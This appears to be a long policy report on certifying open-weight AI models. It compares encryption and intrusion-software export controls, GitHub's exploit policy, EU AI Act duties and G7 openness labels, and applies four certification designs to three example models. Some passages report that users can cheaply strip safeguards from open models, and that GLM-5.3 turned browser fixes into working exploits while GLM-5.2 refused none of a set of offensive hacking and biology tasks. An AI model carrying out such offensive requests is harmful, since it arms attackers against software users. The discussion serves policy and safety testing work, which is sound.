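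This arrangement put a small duty on the publisher and none on the user, so it is compatible with the freedom to use software for any purpose. But it is a poor model for a safety criterion, because nearly every developer would send an email, and the email did nothing to stop criminals from encrypting their messages. The government had in effect accepted that harm so that everyone else could use strong encryption.

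### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. Each member then writes the list into its own law. The group once dealt mainly with conventional weapons and technology such as advanced radar, according to an op-ed in The Hill by a technical expert on the US negotiating team. In December 2013 it added two kinds of cyber product, "intrusion software" and systems for monitoring internet traffic. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* traces the additions to proposals by France and the United Kingdom.

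The intrusion control covered the platforms that deliver and command intrusion programs, and the technology for developing those programs, but not the programs themselves. It was meant to regulate commercial spyware such as FinFisher. But Just Security, a law and policy website, warned that the wording did not clearly separate such products from information about security flaws, or even from software that installs routine updates. It expected security companies to face extra legal costs and unintended liability.

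The dispute became heated in 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the control. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes the researchers' main objection, that a control on "technology for the development" of intrusion software would have included proofs of concept, the small programs researchers write to show that a flaw is real. A researcher might have needed a licence to send one to a colleague abroad.

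The proposed rules exempted published work, but academic researchers pointed out in their comments that private correspondence about a flaw had no exemption. A careful researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker in private, so that the maker can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. The proposal would therefore have burdened researchers who reported a flaw privately, but not those who published it.

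The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after receiving many hostile comments. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would try to have the intrusion controls removed altogether. The other members did not agree to full removal, but in December 2017 they accepted exemptions for vulnerability disclosure (reporting flaws to people who can fix them) and for responding to cyber incidents. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who worked on the new text, told CyberScoop that people doing either kind of work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. Some uncertainty remained, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) still had to address how the US version of the control treats development technology exported for these purposes.

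Both exemptions depend on the purpose of a transfer. That can work when an exporter knows the recipient and the reason for the transfer, but someone who posts a file publicly knows neither. The exemptions also removed a burden from defenders, which is not the same as reducing the sale of spyware.

### Exploit code on GitHub

In March 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's proof-of-concept exploit for a flaw in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Attackers were already using the flaw, and GitHub said its policies did not allow such code in those circumstances. Because Microsoft owns GitHub, many people suspected that GitHub had acted to protect Microsoft.

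The complaints led GitHub to propose clearer rules, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Updates Policies on Vulnerability Research, Exploits*. GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) put a draft online at the end of April and gave the public about a month to comment. GitHub published the final version on 4 June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) and thanked researchers for their suggestions.

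The revised policy explicitly permits dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. The Hacker News (2021) reported that GitHub told users it would "assume positive intention". The policy bans using the platform in direct support of unlawful attacks, for example to deliver malicious programs to victims or to run the servers that control an attack. GitHub's current text limits this ban to technical harms, such as downtime or loss of data. It also exempts cases where there was a dual-use purpose before the abuse began, so a researcher's demonstration is not banned merely because criminals have copied it.

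GitHub can still restrict dual-use content that people are actively abusing on a large scale. Techzine describes this power as a last resort. GitHub may first put the content behind an authentication barrier, and may disable or remove it if no milder measure is possible. It also promises to tell the project's owners what it has done.

This condition applies to a hosting service and does not change the software's licence. If GitHub removes a researcher's file, the researcher can publish it elsewhere, and people who have already downloaded it can keep using it. Removal can still help, because a flaw like the one in Exchange is most dangerous before server owners have installed the fix. Delaying some attackers for a few weeks may prevent some attacks, even though determined attackers will get round the removal. The remaining weakness is that GitHub itself decides when abuse is widespread enough,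 even when the flaw is in its parent company's software.

### Tools whose vendors choose their buyers

Vendors of commercial security tools can control access much more tightly than developers of open-source tools can. Fortra vets customers before selling them Cobalt Strike, a program companies use to test their own defences. The Metasploit Framework serves a similar purpose but is open source, so anyone can download it without being vetted.

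Vetting turns away some buyers with bad intentions and gives the vendor a record of who holds a copy. Criminals have still used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike for years. But its vendor, Fortra, can pursue the pirates for copyright infringement, whereas a criminal who downloads Metasploit infringes no copyright because it is open source.

Open projects can't use this method, because they give users permission in advance, without asking them to prove who they are. Just Security makes the same point about AI, warning that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, "destroying the core of open access". During the Wassenaar dispute, some scholars suggested letting verified organisations exchange intrusion software under mutual agreements. That might have spared defenders a lot of paperwork, but only those in organisations covered by the agreements.

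Vetting users is hard even for a company that runs its own service. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Developers of open-weight models know far less about their users than Anthropic did.

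### How export rules treat open weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that reading, a developer who posts model weights on a public website exports them. However, the export regulations do not apply to published software and technology, which is also why published encryption source code is exempt.

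In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined limits on chip exports with a new control on model weights. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the weight control as covering certain advanced closed-weight models. According to *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, exporting these weights would have required a licence for every destination. The default would have been approval for a group of allied countries and refusal for all others. Published weights were exempt, and so were models derived from them, with some exceptions.

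*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this exemption left most open development outside the controls, although the government could not effectively regulate published weights anyway. The result resembled the 2015 proposal on intrusion software. A company that could not send its weights to one laboratory outside the allied countries could have published them for every laboratory in the world. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid needing a licence, but the example shows that the rule depended on whether weights were secret rather than how dangerous they were.

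The rule never took practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and many accounts date its end to that announcement. BIS formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule also deletes the export classification for model weights.

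The new rule does control computing power. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. This fits Khawam's view that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one such chokepoint because developers need them before they have any weights to publish. But a limit on chips doesn't show whether a particular model is safe, so a certifier can learn little from it.

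Export controls have recently been stricter for closed models than for open ones. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the Commerce Department's authority for its order to Anthropic, since users of a hosted model receive answers and never see the weights. Access to the weights probably would count as a release of technology, so an open release is more clearly an export, yet the exemption for published material protects it. The practical reason for this protection, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported that the department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models by 1 July.

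The White House made a similar distinction in its August guidelines. It asked developers to voluntarily submit the closed models most capable at cybersecurity for government testing before release, but exempted US open-weight models, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The administration had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

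Critics disagree about the exemption. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models, including the restrictions some officials had suggested for Chinese ones, but argues that developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread, and would abandon export controls that miss their aims. The first position is closer to what a certifier could do, since a test before publication does not decide who may have the model, as an export licence does.

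If the government required a licence to publish weights, developers would probably cite Bernstein. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, have already cited it, comparing weights to code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to that bill "quite weak", and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are models of expression and so have a claim to the strongest protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and would build speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

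Comparing model weights to Snuffle's source code looks strained, because programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas and nobody reads billions of weights for that purpose. In any case, the First Amendment restrains only governments, so private certifiers may refuse a label for reasons that would not justify a ban. That would change if a law made the label a condition of publishing.

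### How far the analogy holds

| Feature | Encryption and security tools | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Anyone can make perfect copies and send them abroad | The same |
| Who benefits | Attackers and defenders use the same program | The same |
| Purpose | Usually one job, or a few related ones | A great many jobs, most of them unrelated to security |
| Cost of making one | A skilled programmer can often work from a published description | Few organisations can train a leading model, though many can adapt one |
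| How the danger ends | An exploit stops working on machines whose owners install the fix | No single fix removes the need to guard against a model's abilities |

GitHub's approach is hard to transfer to general-purpose models. A reviewer can assess whether a piece of exploit code serves research or an attack in progress, but a general-purpose model nearly always serves both, along with many other purposes. A certifier has to test for particular abilities instead.

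Safety checks before a model's release have an advantage over controls on encryption. Those controls could achieve only so much because a programmer abroad could write an equivalent program from a paper. A leading model takes large amounts of computing power to train, so a check before release would have to reach only a small number of developers. This advantage disappears once the model is published, because copying and retraining it cost little. It is also small if another developer has already published an equally capable model.

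The last row of the table matters most. By removing the Exchange code, GitHub gave server owners time to protect themselves. People who are defrauded with a model's help, or whose faces appear in fake images, have no update to install that would protect them. A short delay therefore helps less against most misuse of models than it did against the Exchange flaw.

For hacking ability, however, a delay can work much as it did then. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws, software makers who get it first can use it to find and repair flaws in their own products. Z.AI's trial of GLM-5.3 with security partners resembles a researcher's private warning to a software maker. Such a trial is most useful when tests show that a model would add substantially to attackers' abilities.

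The Wassenaar dispute is also a useful precedent, because researchers who test whether users can remove a model's safeguards do the kind of work that the 2013 wording threatened. A certifier that penalised researchers for publishing successful attacks on certified models would discourage the people most likely to find faults. It should let them publish once the developer has had a fixed time to respond.

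A certifier could follow the encryption rule in requiring notice instead of permission, but ask for a more useful notice that includes the internet address and hash of each release and a contact who answers.

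## How EU law defines open source AI and adds safety duties

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers from some paperwork if they release a model openly, but adds safety duties for the most powerful models, whatever their licence. The Act covers developers anywhere in the world who supply a model on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even if they charge nothing for it.

### Duties that an open release removes

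The rules in this section cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission enforces the rules and explained its approach in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many operations. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules however many operations its training took, so they would not apply to the university's hotline model.

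| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
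| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption in Article 53 of the Act, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. EU lawmakers reasoned that such a release is already transparent. They kept the duties on copyright and on summarizing training content because a developer can publish a model openly without revealing what it was trained on. The summary provides much less information than the list of links that let Thiel find abuse images in LAION-5B.

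The lawmakers' reasoning is weak on safety. Other people can test a model whose weights are published, but they cannot tell from the weights which tests the developer ran or what the results were. The developer must describe the model's capabilities and limitations, but a vague model card might meet that requirement. A certifier that copied this exemption would stop asking for test results for small health chatbots, although their mistakes could hurt patients. The certifier could reward openness more safely by waiving only the documents that reviewers can reconstruct from the published files.

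### Which licences qualify

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A qualifying licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Four kinds of term would disqualify it:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components
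- an extra licence for users above a certain scale
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

Llama 4's threshold of 700 million monthly users therefore disqualifies it from the exemption, and Kimi K3's separate agreement for companies that sell access to AI models probably does the same for that model. The Commission also counts some indirect ways of making money as payment, such as collecting users' personal data for purposes other than the model's security. Developers may still sell optional support.

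The European Commission does, however, allow "specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict usage" where a use would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

This is hard to square with an earlier passage in the same section, under which a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure attribution and sharing on similar terms. The Commission does not explain how to reconcile the two passages. The most likely reading is that safety restrictions are a narrow exception, because the later passage would otherwise have no effect, but a court could disagree.

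On that reading, some responsible AI licences might qualify. BLOOM's ban on generating information for asylum procedures has a reasonable chance of being accepted because it protects fundamental rights. Its ban on medical advice looks less proportionate, because it applies even if a doctor checks every answer. BigCode's narrower version would have a better chance. BLOOM's rule that users must disclose machine-written text "in any context" covers many harmless uses, and a developer could lose the exemption over a single clause like this.

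Under the Open Source AI Definition, by contrast, even a narrow and proportionate ban disqualifies a system. The two definitions differ partly because the OSI wants people to know they can use a system without asking permission, whereas the Commission is deciding which developers need not produce certain documents. The Commission's approval of such a ban does not make it clearer or easier to enforce.

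The two definitions differ on access as well. The Commission lets developers verify users' identities as a security measure, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. This conflicts with the OSI's rule that nobody should have to ask for permission. The EU exemption also does not require developers to release training code or the detailed information about training data that the OSI demands, so a model can be "free and open-source" under EU law without meeting the OSI's definition of open source AI.

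### The G7's labels and its statement on risk

The labels that the G7 digital ministers approved on 29 May 2026 are closer to the OSI's position. Any restriction on use, including one for safety, puts a model in the lowest of four categories, "Weights Available". A model with a narrow safety clause could therefore count as open source for the Commission but not even as "Open Weights" for the G7, which includes three EU countries.

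| | Open Source AI Definition | Commission's guidelines | G7's "Open Weights" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban on a dangerous use | Not allowed | Allowed if proportionate | Not allowed |
| Extra licence for very large companies | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Training code | Required | Not required | Not required |

The G7 reserves its two highest labels for models released with their training code. "Open Source AI" also requires the training data, unless sharing them is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative describes this exception as narrower than its own. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the data without exception. The ministers consider openness a spectrum and want anyone who calls a model "open" to state which parts are available and on what terms.

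They also wrote that openness should be assessed in light of "dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks", but none of the labels depends on such an assessment. They called for more work on malicious use of AI that is "not fully open", although criminals can misuse a fully open model just as easily. In a separate declaration, the G7 (2026) ministers recognised that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical and biological capabilities. The typology is non-binding, and a certifier could use it to describe a release and add its own safety criteria.

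### Safety duties above the threshold

In the Act, systemic risk means the danger of large-scale harm from a model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

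*Recital 104* states that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse a model that presents systemic risk from the Act's duties. This is consistent with the lawmakers' case for exempting other open models, because publishing information about a danger does not remove it.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. Early notice is especially useful for open-weight models because the Commission can raise concerns before copies circulate. A developer may argue that its model does not present systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

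These duties apply to the producer and do not change the licence, so they are compatible with the freedom to use a model for any purpose. But some are poorly suited to open weights. Protecting weights from theft achieves little once anyone can download them. If a model would be dangerous without safeguards that users can easily remove, keeping the weights private may be the developer's only adequate way to reduce the risk.

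The Commission normally treats people who modify a model as its new providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This exempts both a clinic that retrains a model on local records and someone who strips out a model's safeguards, which takes little computing power. The Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original developer cannot foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should anticipate smaller ones, and OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is one way to do so.

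### How well compute predicts capability

The Commission calls training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, an "imperfect proxy" for what the model can do. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number.

In December 2026, Anthropic published new evidence against the proxy. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gives figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. He attributed this to better training methods and argued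 that compute had become an insufficient indicator of capability. Many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which adds that the compute figures include later stages of training.

The disclosure weakens the case for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations more than the case for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed only the EU's threshold. Anthropic still wants a compute threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models.

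The EU's threshold will still become less reliable if training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2026 would take 2 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and about 7 × 10²⁴ in 2028, below the threshold. Releasing the 2028 model openly would add little risk if people could already download equally capable models. But if only closed models had those abilities, the first open-weight version could add a great deal of risk without triggering the presumption.

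The rules for counting compute leave another gap, because developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, called distillation, and need not count the compute that went into the larger model. The small model can therefore have much of the larger one's ability while staying below the threshold. Specialised models can fall outside the rules entirely. For example, the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested probably would not count as general-purpose.

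Replacing compute with another single number would not solve the problem. Radar Digital notes that three versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Anthropic proposes combining several measures, including tests of the finished model, and giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal processes.

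A certifier can still use compute as a simple first filter. It could require full testing of every model above a threshold, and ask developers of smaller models about distillation and about abilities in biology or hacking. Because low compute doesn't prove that a model is safe, the certifier should, like the Commission, keep the power to test models below the threshold.

The Act's basic structure is also worth copying because developers cannot avoid the duties for systemic risk by choosing an open licence, or fulfil those duties by adding use restrictions. A model whose licence forbids 13 uses, as BLOOM's does, would face the same evaluation as one under Apache 2.0.

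### The rules in force in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The amendment did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, 2026). The consolidated text keeps both the open-source exemption and its exception for systemic risk (European Union, *General-purpose AI models*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

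The amendment also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission announced in December that the ban on "nudification" apps had begun to apply. The ban covers open-source systems too, because the Act's open-source exemption does not extend to prohibited systems, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025).

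Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers a system that was not intended to make such images if users can foreseeably make them "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Regulators therefore have to consider how easily users can get around a safeguard. But if a developer publishes only weights, the weights may count as a model rather than a system, and the ban would then apply to whoever builds an app with them.

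Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the rules for general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to weights and appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. The Commission therefore chooses the evaluator, as the regulator did in the reformed audits in Gujarat. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding, a power that for open-weight models is most useful before release.

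Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. If they sign it, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments and may consider those commitments when setting a fine. Developers who do not sign must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information.

Among developers of large open-weight models, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, while Meta announced that July that it would not. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. It remained subject to the Act's underlying duties.

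A developer can avoid those duties by clearly excluding the EU market, but the exclusion must also cover products sold there that contain the model. Meta bans European companies from using Llama 4's multimodal models, which may not be enough because it lets Europeans use other people's products that contain them. When an exclusion is complete, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes responsible as the model's provider. That company may know much less than the original developer about how the model was trained and what it can do.

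## Four certification designs applied to three models

A certifier can leave safety duties to the law or set its own. The four main certification designs give different results for a crop-disease classifier, a health chatbot and a very large general-purpose model.

### The four designs

An openness-only certifier checks whether people may use, study, modify and share a system, and leaves safety to the law. The OSI takes this position, although it does not certify individual systems. The Linux Foundation's framework also leaves safety out. The best argument for the design is that laws reach people who would never apply for a label, and courts can impose fines or prison sentences, while a certifier can only refuse its label. The label also keeps one clear meaning. But the design works only where adequate laws exist, which is a serious problem for a label meant for use worldwide. Stinckwich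 and colleagues warn that institutions without clear rules may struggle to ensure transparency and accountability.

A single label can require both openness and safety. The DPGA comes closest to this, although its published rules set no measured safety limits. Gimpel and Mirón Torres write that an AI system "either is or isn't a DPG". A yes-or-no answer suits a ministry without AI specialists, and a developer can't make up for dangerous behaviour by publishing more code. The drawback is that buyers can't tell from a refusal whether a model is safe but has closed data, or gives dangerous advice.

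The graded design describes how open a model is and attaches a short risk annex. The closest proposal comes from Stinckwich and colleagues, who would also keep the DPG designation. Their annex would cover social and economic value, risk, long-term sustainability and the health of the community that maintains the model. RedMonk and the G7 ministers also treat openness as a spectrum, and RedMonk adds that adoption of the OSI's all-or-nothing definition has been minimal after two years. Because a model has many parts, a graded description gives buyers more information than a single verdict. However, they have to interpret it themselves, and no test result can disqualify a model.

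The two-label design awards openness and safety labels separately. The Digital Public Goods Alliance comes fairly close with its AI collection, which adds safety criteria for products that are already DPGs, but a model cannot join on safety alone. The G7 ministers also treated the subjects separately. According to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities*, they backed the openness terms and welcomed the revised Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which covers AI risks. With two labels, "open" keeps its meaning, and a safe model with closed data can still earn the safety label. The drawbacks are a second assessment and the risk that developers advertise only the label they earned.

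Suppose the openness-only and two-label certifiers use the OSI's definition of open source AI, the single-label certifier uses the DPGA's stricter rule on training data, and the graded certifier uses the three classes of the Model Openness Framework. Suppose also that the single-label and two-label certifiers require an independent safety test suited to the model.

### A crop-disease classifier

A university has trained a small model to recognise disease in photographs of cassava leaves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a real model of this kind, which farmers in East Africa run on their phones without a signal. The university publishes the weights, the code and all the photographs under open licences, so the model meets every certifier's openness rules.

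The model can harm farmers by missing a disease or by raising a false alarm that leads them to destroy healthy plants. The certifiers that test for safety require the model to detect at least 85% of infected plants in each of three regions. An agricultural college runs the test and finds that the model detects 91% on the coast, 88% near the lakes and 79% in the highlands.

The openness-only certifier approves the model without looking at these figures. The graded certifier places it in Class I and publishes all three figures, so a highland cooperative knows to be careful with the model. The other two certifiers withhold the safety approval until the university adds photographs from the highlands and raises the lowest score to 86%. A pass mark gives the university a stronger reason to repair the model than a published figure would, at least if it wants the label.

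The certifiers also need a limit on false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants are infected, and the model finds 88 of them but wrongly flags 8% of the 900 healthy ones. Then 72 of its 160 warnings, or 45%, are false alarms. If the certifiers counted only missed infections, the university could pass by making the model flag more plants.

An agriculture ministry or the project's funder could reasonably pay for the test, since the university earns nothing from the model.

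### A health adviser for a small language

A charity has built a chatbot that answers health questions in a language with 200,000 speakers. It further trained an existing open model on public texts and 30,000 confidential clinic notes. It publishes the weights and code under open licences and describes the notes in detail, but privacy law forbids sharing them.

People who speak such a language may have no good alternative. Even for Khmer, which has millions of speakers, a government official told Stinckwich and colleagues that AI that didn't support the language would be useless to Cambodians.

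The OSI's definition allows for the missing notes. The G7 ministers' "Open Source AI" label does too, if the charity fully describes where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. The charity may still fail because of the model it started from. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the OSI requires. If the charity built on one of those, it would probably be refused. It could instead use a model like the one from a Swiss public consortium, which released the model's weights, data and training code.

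If the charity chose such a base model, the openness-only certifier approves the chatbot and the graded certifier puts it in Class II. The single-label certifier rejects the chatbot because the clinic notes are closed, so it has no reason to test the chatbot's advice.

The two-label certifier can still assess safety. It requires that fewer than 2% of answers be dangerous, such as by giving the wrong dosage. If nurses ask 300 questions and find three dangerous answers, the observed rate is 1%, but the charity may have been lucky. A chatbot with a true rate of 2.6% would do at least that well about one time in 20. With six dangerous answers to 600 questions, the observed rate is still 1%, but the true rate at which a chatbot would do at least that well one time in 20 falls to just under 2%.

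If writing a question and marking the answer takes a nurse 15 minutes, 600 questions take 150 hours. Few nurses speak the language, and those who do are also needed to treat patients. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) promotes free testing software, including Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, to support safety through "tools not rules". Such software can run the questions and record the answers, but the work still requires nurses who understand the local words people use for symptoms such as fever. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend national or regional evaluation centres. A centre could employ the nurses, keep the questions secret and reuse them for other chatbots. The health ministry or an international funder would have to pay, because otherwise the charity would have to take money from its own service.

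The certifier must also check whether the chatbot repeats anything from the clinic notes. Outsiders can try to extract private details from the weights, but only someone with access to the notes can confirm that a detail is real. A reviewer would have to compare the extracted details with the notes inside the clinic, under a duty of confidentiality. If the chatbot passes both tests, it earns both labels.

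### A very large general model

A company plans to publish a model with 3 trillion parameters that can write software, analyse documents and find security flaws. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is that large, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The company will release the weights, a technical report, test results and brief descriptions of the model and its data under open licences. It will not describe the training data in enough detail for anyone to build an equivalent system.

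Such a model would be only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading open-weight models and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate estimates for general ability and for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured the gap in cybersecurity, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

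| Estimate | What it covers | Gap to closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model | 177 days |

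The estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap in cybersecurity grew between July and October. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, which suggests the gap has narrowed over the longer term. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

These gaps roughly indicate how long defenders could use an ability before it became downloadable. They don't measure marginal risk, which depends largely on what people can already download.

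The danger from leading open-weight models is real. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker might not need to remove any safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave the earlier GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them.

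The two-label certifier therefore asks for a test after hostile retraining, before the company releases the weights. The company can afford this, since Stinckwich and colleagues put the cost of training a single large language model at $300 million to $400 million, and a $3 million study would add at most 1%. If the retrained model solves 12 more hacking tasks than the best downloadable model, and the certifier's limit is five, the certifier refuses the safety label. It also refuses the openness label because information about the training data is missing.

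The single-label and openness-only certifiers reject the model over its data, too. If the company later supplied the missing information, the openness-only certifier would have to approve the model despite its hacking ability. The graded certifier puts it in Class III and describes that ability in the annex.

### The results compared

| Design | Crop classifier | Health adviser | Very large model |
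|---|---|---|---|
| Openness only | Passes, even before the repair | Passes, if its base model is open enough | Fails on data |
| Single label | Passes after the repair | Fails on data | Fails on data |
| Graded, with annex | Class I, with results by region | Class II, with its rate of dangerous answers | Class III, with its hacking ability |
| Two labels | Earns both after the repair | Earns both, if its base model is open enough | Earns neither |

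The two-label design gives the most useful results for the two small models, because it rewards the repair to the classifier and includes the health adviser in testing instead of excluding it. It would also be the most expensive to run. The graded design could give buyers nearly as much information if an independent party filled in the annex. If the developer supplied the figures, the health adviser's annex might report 1% after a test of 100 easy questions.

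### A useful model with closed data

The single-label certifier rejected the health adviser without testing it, as the DPGA would reject the tuberculosis model. Defenders of the strict rule can reply that outsiders need the clinic notes to find the cause of a mistake, and that companies would soon cite privacy to withhold data they could lawfully share. A certifier could guard against false privacy claims by having a reviewer confirm that the developer may not lawfully share the data. Independent testing only partly makes up for outsiders' lack of access to the notes.

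Some data is kept closed for reasons other than privacy law. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Those communities may not want the recordings shared even if sharing is legally and technically possible. The G7 exception might therefore not apply, although the communities have a good reason to refuse.

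Stinckwich and colleagues propose a formal arrangement for both kinds of data, such as a trust that holds the data and decides who gets access. The trust would have to state its legal basis, who represents the people concerned, how those people share in the benefits and who is responsible for misuse. Gimpel and Mirón Torres say that the DPGA's current governance work does not cover data with closed or restricted access.

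A separate safety label would let the DPGA keep its open-data rule while an independent tester examines the health-advice chatbot. The chatbot would not become a DPG, but a ministry could see that its advice had passed the test.

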